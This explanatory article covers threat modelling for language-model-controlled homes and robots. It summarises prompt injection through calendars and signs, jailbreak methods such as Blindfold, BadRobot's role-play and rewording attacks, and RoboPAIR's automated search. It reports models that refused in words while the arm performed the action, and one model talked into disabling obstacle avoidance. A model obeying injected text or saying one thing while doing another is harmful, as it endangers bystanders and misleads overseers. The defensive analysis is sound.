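# Threat modelling for home devices, vehicles and robots controlled by language models

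## How a language model comes to control a device

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. Most people know such models as chatbots. Companies now also connect them to lamps, thermostats, door locks, vehicles and factory robots, so that people can operate these machines by asking in ordinary words. An *actuator* is a part that changes the physical world on command, such as a motor, lock, valve or heater. A *device controller* is the whole system in which a model's output leads to commands for actuators. Threat modelling for a device controller means working out who could misuse it, how they would do it, and what the physical effects would be.

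A model often receives words from people other than the one making the request. An assistant that manages a family's calendar also receives the invitations that other people send, and a robot with a camera can pick up writing on a wall. Whether this matters depends on how the system handles those words.

### From a sentence to a motor

*Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) gives "Turn off all the lights except for my bedside lamp" as an example of what people can ask Google's current household assistant to do. The system has to turn this request into commands for particular devices, even though the request doesn't list the lamps or follow a set phrase.

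The steps are easiest to follow in Home Assistant, an open-source program for running household devices, because its developers publish them in detail. When a resident speaks, software turns the sound into text. Home Assistant then compares the sentence with any fixed phrases that the owner has set up. If one matches, the language model never receives the sentence, according to *Anthropic*, Home Assistant's guide to connecting that company's Claude models to a home. Otherwise Home Assistant assembles a *prompt*, which contains the owner's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new request, and sends it to the model with a list of tools. A tool is a small piece of ordinary code with a name, a description and parameters. For example, a tool that switches off lights might take the name of a room as a parameter.

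The model's output is again only text. It may be a reply for the speaker to read aloud or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Home Assistant checks the parameter values against the tool's declared format and runs the tool's code, which sends a command that turns off the lamps. The model then receives the result and can make another call. The sample code in the developers' guide allows up to ten exchanges with the model for a single user request.

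The model can affect the house only through ordinary software, which can refuse a call, but only on grounds that somebody has programmed. The check on a call's values covers only their form, so a well-formed call to open the garage passes whether the idea came from the owner or from a stranger's message. Home Assistant also labels tools to record, for instance, whether a tool only reads, whether it can change or remove something, and whether it reaches outside the system. If a tool's author declares nothing, the software sensibly assumes the least safe answer to each. However, the labels are meant to help the model choose when to call a tool, so they are advice to the component that an attacker would try to mislead. A firmer limit is that, through the built-in interface, the model can reach only the devices the owner has exposed to it and cannot perform administrative tasks.

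A robot adds sensors at the start of the chain. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) describes this chain for a ground robot whose language model runs on another company's servers. One component turns camera images and sensor readings into a structured description of the scene. A second puts this description into the prompt, together with the operator's task, the stored state of the job and the safety rules. The model returns a plan. The *orchestrator*, the component that turns model output into steps for tools or devices, matches the plan to the robot's skills and sends commands over a wireless link, and the robot's own controller drives the motors. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) adds a return path, in which the sensors detect what the action did and the new state goes back to the model, which can correct its plan.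 By then the prompt combines what the operator said, what the developers wrote and what the robot saw.

### Three arrangements

Device controllers differ in what the model passes to the rest of the system, which determines how much anyone can inspect before something moves.

A home assistant passes on the model's tool calls. Google's current product is Gemini for Home, the assistant in Chen and Alexander's example. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists smart-home controls, calendar events, notes and reminders among its free features, and a paid plan adds spoken search of the household's camera recordings. Once a household switches over, everyone in the home can use the assistant at once, and the household can't switch back. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that the product was still in early access on 25 November 2026,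 and that Google was due to retire the older Google Assistant from smart-home devices in August 2027. Amazon's Alexa+ is built along similar lines. Its language models call on groups of systems and instructions, each group handling one kind of task, and can string several such calls together. It matters for security that the same assistant controls the switches and handles a calendar, because other people can add entries to the calendar.

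In a robot with a language-model planner, the model chooses the steps and passes them to other software to carry out. The planner is typically a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July 2026, describes a model that directs a robot through its programming interface, the set of functions that the maker offers to other software. In Google's demonstration, the model calls functions that make Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, walk and move its arm to fetch objects for people. The previous version, as Google DeepMind (2026) presented it in April, could also call Google Search, which means that text from the open web can enter a robot's prompt. The ground robot that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse uses the same arrangement on wheels. This arrangement helps a defender because a person or a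 program can read a step such as "go to the kitchen, pick up the cup" and check it against a rule. In practice a program will have to do the checking, because Google advertises that the robot does not pause between steps, and no person reads that fast.

A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs commands for joints and grippers. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this type. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, humanoid robots running it assembled car components at several Mercedes-Benz factories in Europe with a 96% success rate, though so far only Google's partners have access. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous*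 (2026) describes the model as intended for unstructured real-world environments, meaning places where nobody controls everything the camera sees. Because the output is a stream of joint commands, a reviewer has no sentence to compare with a rule. Software can still cap speed or force, or keep the arm out of a zone, but it has to check the motion itself.

The last two arrangements can overlap. According to UA.News, a reasoning model in Google's platform plans first, and the action model then turns the plan into motion. The reasoning model may well produce a readable plan, which would show what the robot set out to do but not each movement it makes to do it.

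### Why the model cannot dependably tell orders from information

All three arrangements are vulnerable to prompt injection because they rely on a language model. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this weakness with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for security professionals. He thinks many of them have mistaken prompt injection for an old problem.

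The old problem concerns databases, which programs control using a language called SQL. For years, attackers could type SQL into an ordinary text box on a web page and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's entry separately (a "parameterised query"), so the database can never treat the entry as a command.

A language model offers no such separation. The owner's rules, the resident's request and the text of an invitation reach it as one sequence of *tokens* (words or fragments of words), and it uses the whole sequence to compute the next token. Developers can mark which passages are data, train the model to give priority to the developer's instructions, or run a detector over incoming text. These measures make attacks harder, and David C recommends some of them. But he argues that they impose a distinction the underlying technology does not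 make, and concludes that programmers may never be able to fix this vulnerability the way they fixed the other one.

That argument is about how current models work and is not a proof about every future design. But better engineering would not obviously remove a further difficulty. Suppose a resident asks the assistant to set the oven as the recipe says. The recipe is data, but the resident wants the assistant to act on an instruction inside it. If the same page also contains a line about unlocking the back door, both lines are instructions in someone else's text. Only the resident's intention separates them, and the model has to infer that intention from the words it has.

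David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that someone without those privileges can trick into acting for them. He argues that most confused deputies can be fixed but a language model is inherently confusable, so the designer should assume that an attacker can do through the model whatever they could do with direct access to its tools. If a home assistant can unlock the front door, the designer has to plan for the possibility that anyone whose text it reads can unlock the door too.

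### Names for the attacks

An *injection channel* is any route by which an attacker's words or data reach the model's input, such as a family calendar that accepts invitations from outside. Owners can add others without realising it. Home Assistant, for example, offers a setting that lets Claude fetch web pages. For security, Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, but these include addresses from web search results. Home Assistant's guide also includes a sample automation that forwards incoming Telegram messages to the model. If the owner has also given that model control of devices such as lights, anyone who can message the bot can send it input.

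In *direct prompt injection*, the person using the system gives it instructions meant to override its rules. For example, a guest might tell a smart speaker, in an official tone, that the owner's rule against opening the garage for visitors no longer applies.

In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a stranger sends the resident a calendar invitation whose description tells the assistant to open the shutters. Days later, the resident asks what is on for the week, and the assistant reads the entry and opens them. The stranger doesn't have to go near the house, or get the resident to do anything unusual. Researchers have used calendar invitations against Google's Gemini in a similar way.

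A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse. For example, a model might refuse a lodger's plain request that a household robot hold a bedroom door shut with someone inside, but comply when the lodger presents it as a scene in a film. Jailbreaks and injections overlap, since an invitation can contain a jailbreak, but an attacker who wants to open the shutters may not need one. No safety training teaches a model to refuse this ordinary request, which is harmful here because of who makes it.

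Researchers compare attacks by *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attacked system produced the output or action the attacker wanted. If testers plant the same invitation in a test home fifty times and the shutters open in twenty, the rate is 40%. The rate depends on what testers count as success. Huang and colleagues describe work in which a model refused a command in words but still produced the instructions that would carry it out, while other jailbroken models wrote plans that called functions the robot didn't have, so nothing could move. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The rate also doesn't measure how many people would try the attack.

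### The questions of a threat model

A threat model covers five questions about a system: what needs protecting, who might attack it, by what route, with what effect, and what to do about it. Engineers prefer to ask these questions at the design stage, when a change means redrawing a diagram rather than recalling a product. Formal methods include data flow diagrams and the STRIDE checklist of threat types, but the questions make sense without them.

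If an assistant reads the family calendar and controls the front-door lock, the things to protect include the people in the house, their belongings and the record of when they are out. Nagaraja and colleagues name four aims for their robot: safe physical behaviour, a chain from sensing to control that nobody has tampered with, confidential data, and continued operation under attack. Possible attackers include a burglar, a former partner who still has access to the calendar, and a bored teenager. Nagaraja and colleagues also count users who unknowingly pass on a harmful instruction. One possible attack uses a calendar invitation to make the assistant unlock the door. An unlocked door is more dangerous at three in the morning than at noon, and more dangerous still if nobody notices. Designers use rating scales to compare such outcomes with others, such as a heater that runs all night.

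The safest starting point is that of Nagaraja and colleagues, who treat the model as an untrusted adviser and never assume that its output is safe or correct. The designer of the door lock might then require a code on a keypad whatever the model outputs, or might leave the lock off the list of exposed devices. The risk that remains once the chosen controls are in place is the *residual risk*, and with language models it will not be zero. David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may be a poor place to use a language model.

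## How the threats differ from those to a chatbot

Developers already write threat models for chatbots, so anyone who proposes a separate one for device controllers has to show that the existing kind leaves something out. The argument has five premises:

1. A harmless sentence can have a harmful effect, so a filter that looks for harmful words will miss it.
2. No person reads the model's output before it takes effect.
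3. The surroundings become part of the input, and anyone nearby can write on them.
4. The harm can fall on people who never used the system, and some of it is permanent.
5. Stopping the device, or leaving it idle, can also be dangerous.

None of these differences holds for every device, and there is a good objection to each. One objection is based on the *software agent*, a system in which a language model uses tool calls to work on files, accounts and websites but moves nothing physical.

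### Harmless sentences with harmful effects

A filter that checks only the text of a command cannot tell whether it is safe when that depends on the physical surroundings. "Open the window" is an innocent request in almost any conversation, but it is dangerous if the window is on the fourth floor and a toddler is in the room, or if the family is away and somebody is waiting outside. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives the example of "move forward", which is safe in an open space and catastrophic at the edge of a cliff.

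*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on this weakness called Blindfold. The attacker never states the harmful goal to the robot. A second language model, which the attacker runs privately, breaks the goal into ordinary-looking movements and surrounds the damaging one with harmless ones. A rule-based program then checks that the robot could physically perform the sequence. The attacker can speak or type to the robot, as a visitor to a shopping centre might, and has looked at the room beforehand, but knows nothing about the robot's model and gets one attempt.

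The team tested Blindfold with 187 harmful instructions on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which controlled a simulated household robot. Every system had a safeguard that checked both the request and the resulting plan for harm. On every model, more than 80% of Blindfold's versions of the instructions got past the safeguard. The team call this figure the attack success rate, but it doesn't measure whether the plan then worked. When GPT-4o was given the harmful instructions outright, 27.4% got past the safeguard and 26.4% of those achieved their effect, so about 7% of all attempts did simulated harm. With Blindfold, the figures were 93.2% and 77.6%, or about 72% of all attempts. Llama Guard, a model that filters harmful inputs and outputs, still let 86.1% through.

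A machine builder might reply that machines don't depend on word filters. Many have *interlocks*, which block an action unless some physical condition holds. For example, a microwave oven won't run with its door open. If a robot arm can't move fast enough to injure anyone, it may not matter what a stranger says to the model.

Blindfold reports a small test in which GPT-4o controlled a real robotic arm with the manufacturer's safe mode on, which limits speed, acceleration and joint angles. Of 20 harmful instructions, 18 got past the safeguard and the arm carried out 12. A toy stood in for a person and water for a toxic liquid, but the text given to the model described both as real. The test also supplied the objects' coordinates, so that perception errors would not decide the outcome. The result is weak evidence of how often a robot that has to find objects itself would succeed, or of how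 newer models would perform. But it shows that limits on motion do not stop a harmful movement if it is slow and smooth.

An interlock with a better condition, such as one that keeps the gripper away from people, might have stopped some of those 12. But somebody has to think of the condition first, and some misuse involves no physical danger that a condition could detect. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), Chepuri and Srivastava describe a delivery robot that takes a parcel to Room 103 because of a false notice that the destination has changed from Room 101. The robot hits nothing and breaks no speed limit, but its user never authorised the trip. They tested two language models as planners, and in 109 of 240 attacks the planner followed an instruction that departed from its assigned mission. They call these results preliminary and have not yet repeated them in a full robot simulation.

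So the premise still holds for any harm that the designer of the interlocks did not foresee. It is weakest for simple appliances, because they have few dangerous conditions and engineers have known about them for decades.

### No reader between output and effect

A chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but the software in a device controller runs the model's command immediately. This changes how much protection a refusal provides.

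Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadRobot*, built a controller for a robotic arm in which the model fills in two fields, a reply for the system to speak aloud and a list of actions for the arm. Their attackers could only talk to it, like any other user. They identified three kinds of failure:

- **Role-playing:** A prompt that casts the model as a villain affects its actions as well as its speech.
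- **Refusing in words only:** The model writes an apology in the reply field and lists the harmful action in the other field. The attackers encouraged this by insisting on a complete, structured answer.
- **Rewording:** The model refuses a request to poison someone but accepts a description of the movement that would do it. Blindfold later exploited a similar weakness.

A model controlling a robot can refuse a harmful request in words while the robot's arm carries it out. This failure has no real counterpart in a chatbot, because a user who receives only an apology has received nothing harmful.

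Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests, in categories such as physical harm, privacy violation and sabotage, and tried them on five models. The table gives the share of requests for which the model produced the harmful action.

| Model | Direct request | Role-playing | Refusing in words only | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
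| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Yi-Vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |

Researchers collected 100 jailbreak prompts that people had written for chatbots and found that they worked less well on a robot arm than simply asking for the harmful action. The prompts gave the model a new role that clashed with its role as a robot, and when the model did adopt the new role, it tended to stop acting as a robot controller at all. Designers can therefore learn little about what the arm will do from a system's resistance to well-known chatbot jailbreaks.

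In tests on real robot arms running GPT-4 Turbo, with 35 requests for each attack, the attacks succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 23% for direct requests. Zhang and colleagues note that these attacks need physical access to the robot, a carefully written prompt, a dangerous object within reach and no basic safety monitoring. They tried two remedies on LLaVA. Checking that the model's reply matched its action reduced how often it refused in words but still issued the action, from 36% to 21%, but hardly affected attacks that reworded the request. Extra training on simulated physical experience helped against rewording but made the other two failures slightly more common.

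These models are now old, and newer ones refuse more in conversation, but much of that improvement disappears when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five dangerous tasks, with little or no attempt to trick them. The models refused 73% of the time when asked in text how to do the tasks, but between 18% and 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on how they issued commands. On the real robot, six models that directed the grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, never refused when it controlled the real arms.

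Models often misidentified objects, which explains part of this drop. But when the researchers listed the objects for the simulated robot, refusals stayed at 18%. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. In the 174 runs where the real robot complied, the models' responses never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raise these hazards when someone asks in text. The study used one wording for each task, and another language model labelled the simulated runs. The drop was smaller when three models commanded the real robot's joints directly, and they refused 41% of 252 trials.

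Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, isolated the effect more clearly, on a smaller scale. GPT-6 Astra controlled a low-cost arm and received harmful instructions, such as putting a knife into a toy basket. It refused none of the 15 trials and completed the harmful task in four, though it never succeeded with the knife. Grover then showed the same model the opening camera images from those trials and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives. The software around the arm corrected movements that were too fast or out of range, but did not check whether the task should go ahead. The study covered only one model, one robot and three tasks, so it shows that the gap exists but leaves its size uncertain.

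Software agents and physical devices both differ from a chatbot in that no person has to read the model's output before it takes effect. An agent that can delete files or make payments does so as soon as the software accepts the model's call, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which refusals also weakened inside such agents. Developers can restore human review by asking someone to confirm each action. This is practical for a front door that opens a few times a day, but much less so for a robot arm that needs a new command every few seconds.

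*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) draws on *BadRobot* and RoboPAIR, an automated search for prompts that jailbreak robots, to conclude that evaluators have to check more than whether a model agrees to a bad request. They also have to follow the attack through the agent's plan and movements to the final state of the room.

### Surroundings that anyone can write on

People reach a chatbot mainly by typing to it or by planting text in something it looks up. A robot also takes in whatever its camera and microphone pick up. Someone without an account or password can therefore get words to the model by posting a sign in the camera's view or speaking near the microphone.

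How far this applies depends on the sensors. A boiler that takes requests through an app has no camera, although the assistant that controls it may still read messages from strangers. Physical channels are also less convenient for an attacker than email. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists the conditions that an attack through the surroundings depends on, including viewing angle, distance, lighting and whether anything blocks the view. The attacker also usually has to visit the place to put up a notice, and somebody may see them do it.

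Criminals could break into connected locks and cameras long before anyone attached a language model to them, and they still can. A threat model that considered only prompts would miss these attacks, such as a burglar using a stolen password. Nagaraja and colleagues found that ordinary hacking, manipulated sensor data and prompt attacks enter their ground robot at the same points. For example, an intruder can intercept commands or falsify readings on the wireless link between the server and the robot, and the same link can carry back text that the robot's camera has picked up.

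The language model lowers the skill that an attack requires. According to Nagaraja and colleagues, someone who intercepts an operator's request on the network can add instructions that blend in with the legitimate ones. The attacker doesn't have to learn the robot's command format, because the model translates the instructions into commands. A manufacturer can also fix a flaw in a lock's software with an update, but it can't use one to block what a camera sees, because the camera's purpose is to see the room. Controlling devices through a language model therefore increases the number of potential attackers, including some people with no technical ability.

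### People who never used the system

Bad advice from a chatbot often endangers the person who asked, but a robot can also hurt someone who has never spoken to it, such as a child.

In a hospital, one person routinely gives the orders while the robot handles another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as planners for a robot in a simulated room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to give one patient another patient's medicine. On average, 54.4% of a model's responses broke at least one of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No robot carried out the plans. Another language model judged them, and the researchers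 checked only 45 of its judgements by hand. They also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, which may have made some models look less safe than they are in use.

Chatbots can also harm people who never use them, when a user acts on the output. A man can use one to write threats to a former partner, and a nurse can give a patient a wrong dose it suggested. In both cases, a person read the text and chose to act on it, and that person could have stopped and is accountable for the harm. With a device controller, there may be no such person. For example, a resident's innocent question could cause a robot to follow instructions planted by an attacker in another town and injure a child next to it.

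With these devices, harm no longer has to pass through a malicious or careless person to reach a victim, so the threat model must list the people near a device as well as its users. Visitors and children haven't chosen the settings and may not know how to make the device stop.

Whether harm is permanent depends more on the action than on the type of system. A software agent can't recall a confidential email it has sent, whereas a home assistant can turn a lamp back on. Still, nothing can restore a badly burned hand the way a backup can restore a deleted file. Some reversible actions also make irreversible harm possible. A resident can quickly relock the front door, but that does not undo a burglary that took place while it was unlocked.

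### When stopping is dangerous

If developers are unsure about a chatbot's answer, they can have it refuse, which usually just annoys the user. The nearest equivalent for a machine is the emergency stop. Engineers have long relied on it because cutting the power to a fixed arm or a driverless factory cart brings the machine to a harmless stop.

A walking humanoid falls over if its motors are switched off, possibly onto someone. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain that its safe state is therefore to stand still with its motors on and its balancing software working. The team, engineers at Siemens, built a work area around a Unitree G1 humanoid. When someone crosses a row of light beams on the open side, a safety controller radios the robot to stop and stay standing. Engineers can use established methods to estimate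 how often the system will fail before it sends that signal. They have no such estimate for the robot's response, which depends on its balancing software and on an onboard computer without a safety rating.

A robot can also cause harm by doing nothing. One of Nakao and Takemoto's instructions is to ignore an emergency alarm. A robot can comply by staying where it is, which leaves no command for a safety program to inspect. The models refused plausible-sounding instructions of this kind less readily than openly destructive ones. Chepuri and Srivastava note that an outside attacker can also keep a robot stopped with false warnings.

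Many machines, including most devices in a home, have interlocks and emergency stops because stopping is safe for them. A lamp or a robot vacuum cleaner that stops is at worst a nuisance, and an arm bolted to a bench can safely lose power. But stopping is unsafe for a car in a motorway lane, a humanoid robot in mid-step, or the heating in a frail person's flat in January. For devices like these, "if in doubt, stop" is not an adequate rule. Their designers have to decide what a safe state is and make sure that the device can reach it when the model fails.

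### Three kinds of system compared

The objections weaken the distinction between a device controller and a software agent more than the distinction between a device controller and a chatbot. A team that already has a threat model for a software agent can reuse much of it, and should concentrate on where the last two columns of the table differ. The entries describe typical cases.

| | Chatbot | Software agent | Device controller |
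|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | What the user types or uploads, and pages that the chatbot looks up | The same, plus email, files and the results of tool calls | Any of these, plus whatever cameras, microphones and other sensors pick up |
| **Output** | Text or images for a person to read | Changes to files, accounts and websites | Movement, heat or an unlocked door, as well as speech |
| **Victims** | The reader, or someone whom the reader then harms | The account holder, and people whose data or money the agent handles | Anyone near the device, including people who don't know that a model controls it |
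| **Reversibility** | High until somebody acts on the text | Mixed: backups restore files, but nobody can recall a leaked document | Mixed: a thermostat goes back to its old setting, but an injury may be permanent |
| **Time to intervene** | As long as the reader takes to decide | Often none, unless the developer adds a confirmation step | Often none before the action starts, then only as long as it lasts, and stopping it may create a new danger |

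## Who the attackers are and what they can reach

Threat models for company networks often sort attackers by skill and money. Both matter less for attacks on a device controller, because the model does much of the skilled work. What an attacker can achieve depends mostly on their position, which determines what text they can get the model to read and which parts of the system they can reach. The table therefore sorts attackers by position. The motives it lists are plausible examples, and it doesn't show how common each one is.

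| Position | What they can write or touch | What they must know | Plausible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorised user** | Requests to the model, and often its settings and standing instructions | Little more than how to ask | Hurting or spying on somebody nearby |
| **Housemate, partner or guest** | Speech in the room, shared accounts, the device itself | The household's routines, sometimes its passwords | Control, revenge or a prank |
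| **Remote stranger who can send a message** | An email, chat message or invitation that the assistant later reads | An address, and roughly what the assistant can do | Burglary or harassment |
| **Passer-by** | A sign in the camera's view, or speech near a microphone | Where the sensors are | Mischief, or stealing what a robot carries |
| **Someone on the local network** | Traffic between the device, its hub and its server | A Wi-Fi password or a weak point, and some technical skill | Spying, or preparing a break-in |
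| **Compromised online service** | Whatever the service sends back, such as a web page or a forecast | That device controllers use the service | Extortion, or reaching many homes at once |
| **Supplier of the model** | The model's behaviour, before anyone installs it | What the robot will do, and how to train a model | Sabotage, or an employee's grudge |

One person can occupy several of these positions or move between them. A partner who moves out is no longer a housemate, but can still log in remotely as an authorised user if nobody changes the password. Nagaraja and colleagues also allow attackers to combine abilities in their analysis. They include an attacker with sustained physical access to the robot, who fits hardware between its camera and its computer to alter the images without needing software privileges. In a home, this attacker would most likely be a resident or a repairer.

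A compromised service sends its altered answer to every assistant that requests a recipe or a forecast from it, so its operator doesn't have to pick a household as the sender of a calendar invitation does. Nagaraja and colleagues distinguish services that the robot's own software calls from those that the language model's provider calls while the model is planning. When the provider makes the call, the robot's owner cannot filter the answer, because it reaches the model without passing through anything the owner runs.

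Every threat model also leaves out some attackers. Nagaraja and colleagues exclude tampering with the model before delivery, because they assume another company hosts it, and they exclude threats that require the attacker to start with privileged access. These limits are reasonable for a robot that operators control through a server, but a designer who applied them to a home would leave out the partner who installed the system and holds the administrator's password.

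### People who share the home

Research on domestic abuse gives strong reasons to include that partner in the threat model. For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people in the United States who support victims of partner abuse, as well as three victims. The interviewees described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices, from spying with hidden GPS trackers to harassment with thermostats and light bulbs. Many abusers don't need to break in. Earlier research cited in the paper found that abusers often set up the devices themselves, and that whoever installs a device has the most control over it and may deliberately restrict what other residents can do. The interviews also showed that stopping the abuse is nearly impossible for someone who still lives with the abuser.

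The same researchers looked for evidence beyond interviews. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *Abuse Vectors*, ran 25,000 Google searches and examined 320 of the resulting pages, about half of them relevant. They found 32 types of device that people use, or could use, against partners, relatives, friends, roommates and colleagues. They sorted the abuse into four patterns:

- **Covert spying:** The abuser hides a device made for spying, such as a tracker in a car.
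- **Unauthorised access:** The abuser gets into a device that they have no right to use.
- **Repurposing:** The abuser turns an ordinary device to spying or harassment.
- **Intended use:** The device's normal function already allows spying or harassment.

They consider intended use potentially the most worrying pattern. It is certainly the most awkward for a security engineer, because the device has no flaw to repair. Web pages show that these attackers exist and what they do, but cannot show how common any of this is, since most victims presumably never post about it.

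Designers can easily miss attackers who live in the home. In *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018), researchers interviewed owners of connected devices, and none mentioned that one resident might use a device against another. The researchers warned against treating this as reassurance, because people at risk at home are less likely to volunteer for such a study. A company that asks its customers what worries them will probably hear about hackers. In *Threat Me Right* (2025), Turk, Talas and Hutchings argue that existing threat-modelling tools focus on technical systems and are poorly suited to threats between people. They propose a framework called HARMS and test it on smart speakers with virtual assistants.

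*Security Through Care* (Slupska, 2021) adapts the standard questions of threat modelling to cover abuse. The designer first lists features that an abuser could misuse, such as location tracking, and connects them to common forms of abuse. The designer then looks for design changes that would reduce the abuse. After release, the company monitors the product for abuse to check whether the analysis was right.

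Most of this evidence comes from devices without language models, so applying it to devices controlled by them takes some inference. Alshehri and Ben Salem (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, concluded that smart homes make abuse by partners more effective and less risky for the abuser. A language model could strengthen both effects. With spoken search of camera recordings, someone who wants to know when a partner went out can ask the assistant instead of watching hours of video. This is intended use in the sense of *Abuse Vectors*. Whoever writes the assistant's standing instructions can also tell it to ignore a resident's requests to turn up the heating, and the resident may never see the instruction.

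A robot can also act on a person directly. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in everyday scenarios, such as helping an older adult at home. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. IMPO's *Popular AI Models Aren’t Ready to Safely Power Robots* reports that the models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. People who rely on such aids compared this to breaking their leg. The results don't show how the newest models would respond, but a cruel relative could plausibly tell a robot to take a mobility aid away.

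### RoboPAIR: the user as attacker

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested how much a hostile user could get out of the robots of that time. They chose three systems that give the attacker different amounts of access:

- **White-box:** The attacker has everything, including the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The target was Dolphins, an open-source driving model from NVIDIA that takes a short video and a text request.
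- **Grey-box:** The attacker knows the model, its standing instructions and the design of the system, but cannot adjust the sensors or get past the functions that the robot offers to the model. The target was a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner.
- **Black-box:** The attacker can only talk to the robot. The target was the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that passed spoken requests to GPT-3.5.

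The RoboPAIR method uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a request and the robot's model answers it. A third model scores the answer from one to ten for how fully it complies, and a fourth scores whether the robot could execute it. Both scores go back to the attacking model, which tries again, for up to ten rounds. RoboPAIR includes the fourth model because PAIR, an older method for attacking chatbots, often produced stories or commands for functions the robot didn't have.

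Each robot had five trials on each of seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into pedestrians. The table gives the number of successes in each robot's 35 trials.

| Method | Dolphins (white-box) | Jackal (grey-box) | Go2 (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Asking again with fewer details | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| A fixed, hand-written template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
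| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The row about asking again is better evidence of who could be an attacker than the perfect scores that attracted attention. After a refusal, the researchers left out the part that made the request sound harmful and described the movement. This worked almost as often as the automated search and required no technical knowledge. Robey and colleagues ask whether methods like theirs are necessary.

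The columns measure different things. Dolphins produced only written driving plans, whereas a trial on the Go2 counted as a success only if the robot physically did what the attacker asked. The black-box label also needs a qualification, because an attacker who starts with only voice access may end up learning a good deal about the system. The team got the robot to recite its standing instructions, ran RoboPAIR on their own computers against a copy of the setup, and then read the resulting requests to the robot through its phone app. They could not be certain that the robot used GPT-3.5, so they repeated the search against GPT-4, and all 35 trials succeeded again.

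A user could also reach parts of the Go2 that they should not have been able to reach. The robot's model could call 24 functions, including one that switched obstacle avoidance on or off. The team got the model to turn it off, and the robot would then walk into whatever was in front of it. A better-behaved model would have refused, but the designers could also have left that function out.

Robey and colleagues shared a draft with NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree before publishing. Their results describe these companies' systems in 2024, so they can't show whether current products have the same weaknesses. But in tests by Sun and colleagues, current models refused far less often when controlling a robot than in conversation. Those results give no reason to drop the hostile user from a threat model.

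### Does an owner who misuses their own robot count?

The attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access to the robot, and the owner is the person most likely to have it. One objection to treating owners as attackers is that security normally protects a system on its owner's behalf, and an owner who tells a robot to knock someone over has not broken into anything. The owner could have done the same harm without the robot, and can usually defeat whatever safeguards the manufacturer adds, for instance by installing a different model. On this view, the owner's misuse is a matter for the criminal law, and a manufacturer that tries to prevent it will mostly annoy honest customers.

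The objection is partly right, because passwords can't keep out the person who sets them, and a determined owner with technical skill will remain a residual risk. But it depends on the owner being the person security should protect, and the owner may be the least likely victim among the people in the room with a robot. Research on domestic abuse describes attackers who have every permission the system can give and victims who have hardly any. If a threat model defines an attack as use without permission, this abuse will count as normal operation.

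The effort that misuse takes also matters. Almost any abusive partner could rephrase a request after a refusal, but few will replace a robot's software, so a control that fails against a skilled owner can still work against an ordinary one.

The owner should count as an attacker wherever the device can affect somebody else. Identity checks are useless against an owner, so other controls are needed. A limit on force applies to whoever is speaking, and a visible way to stop the robot helps the person next to it. The case for treating the owner as an attacker is weaker if they live alone and can endanger only themselves, and ordinary product safety probably covers that situation better.

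### MuTRAP: the supplier as attacker

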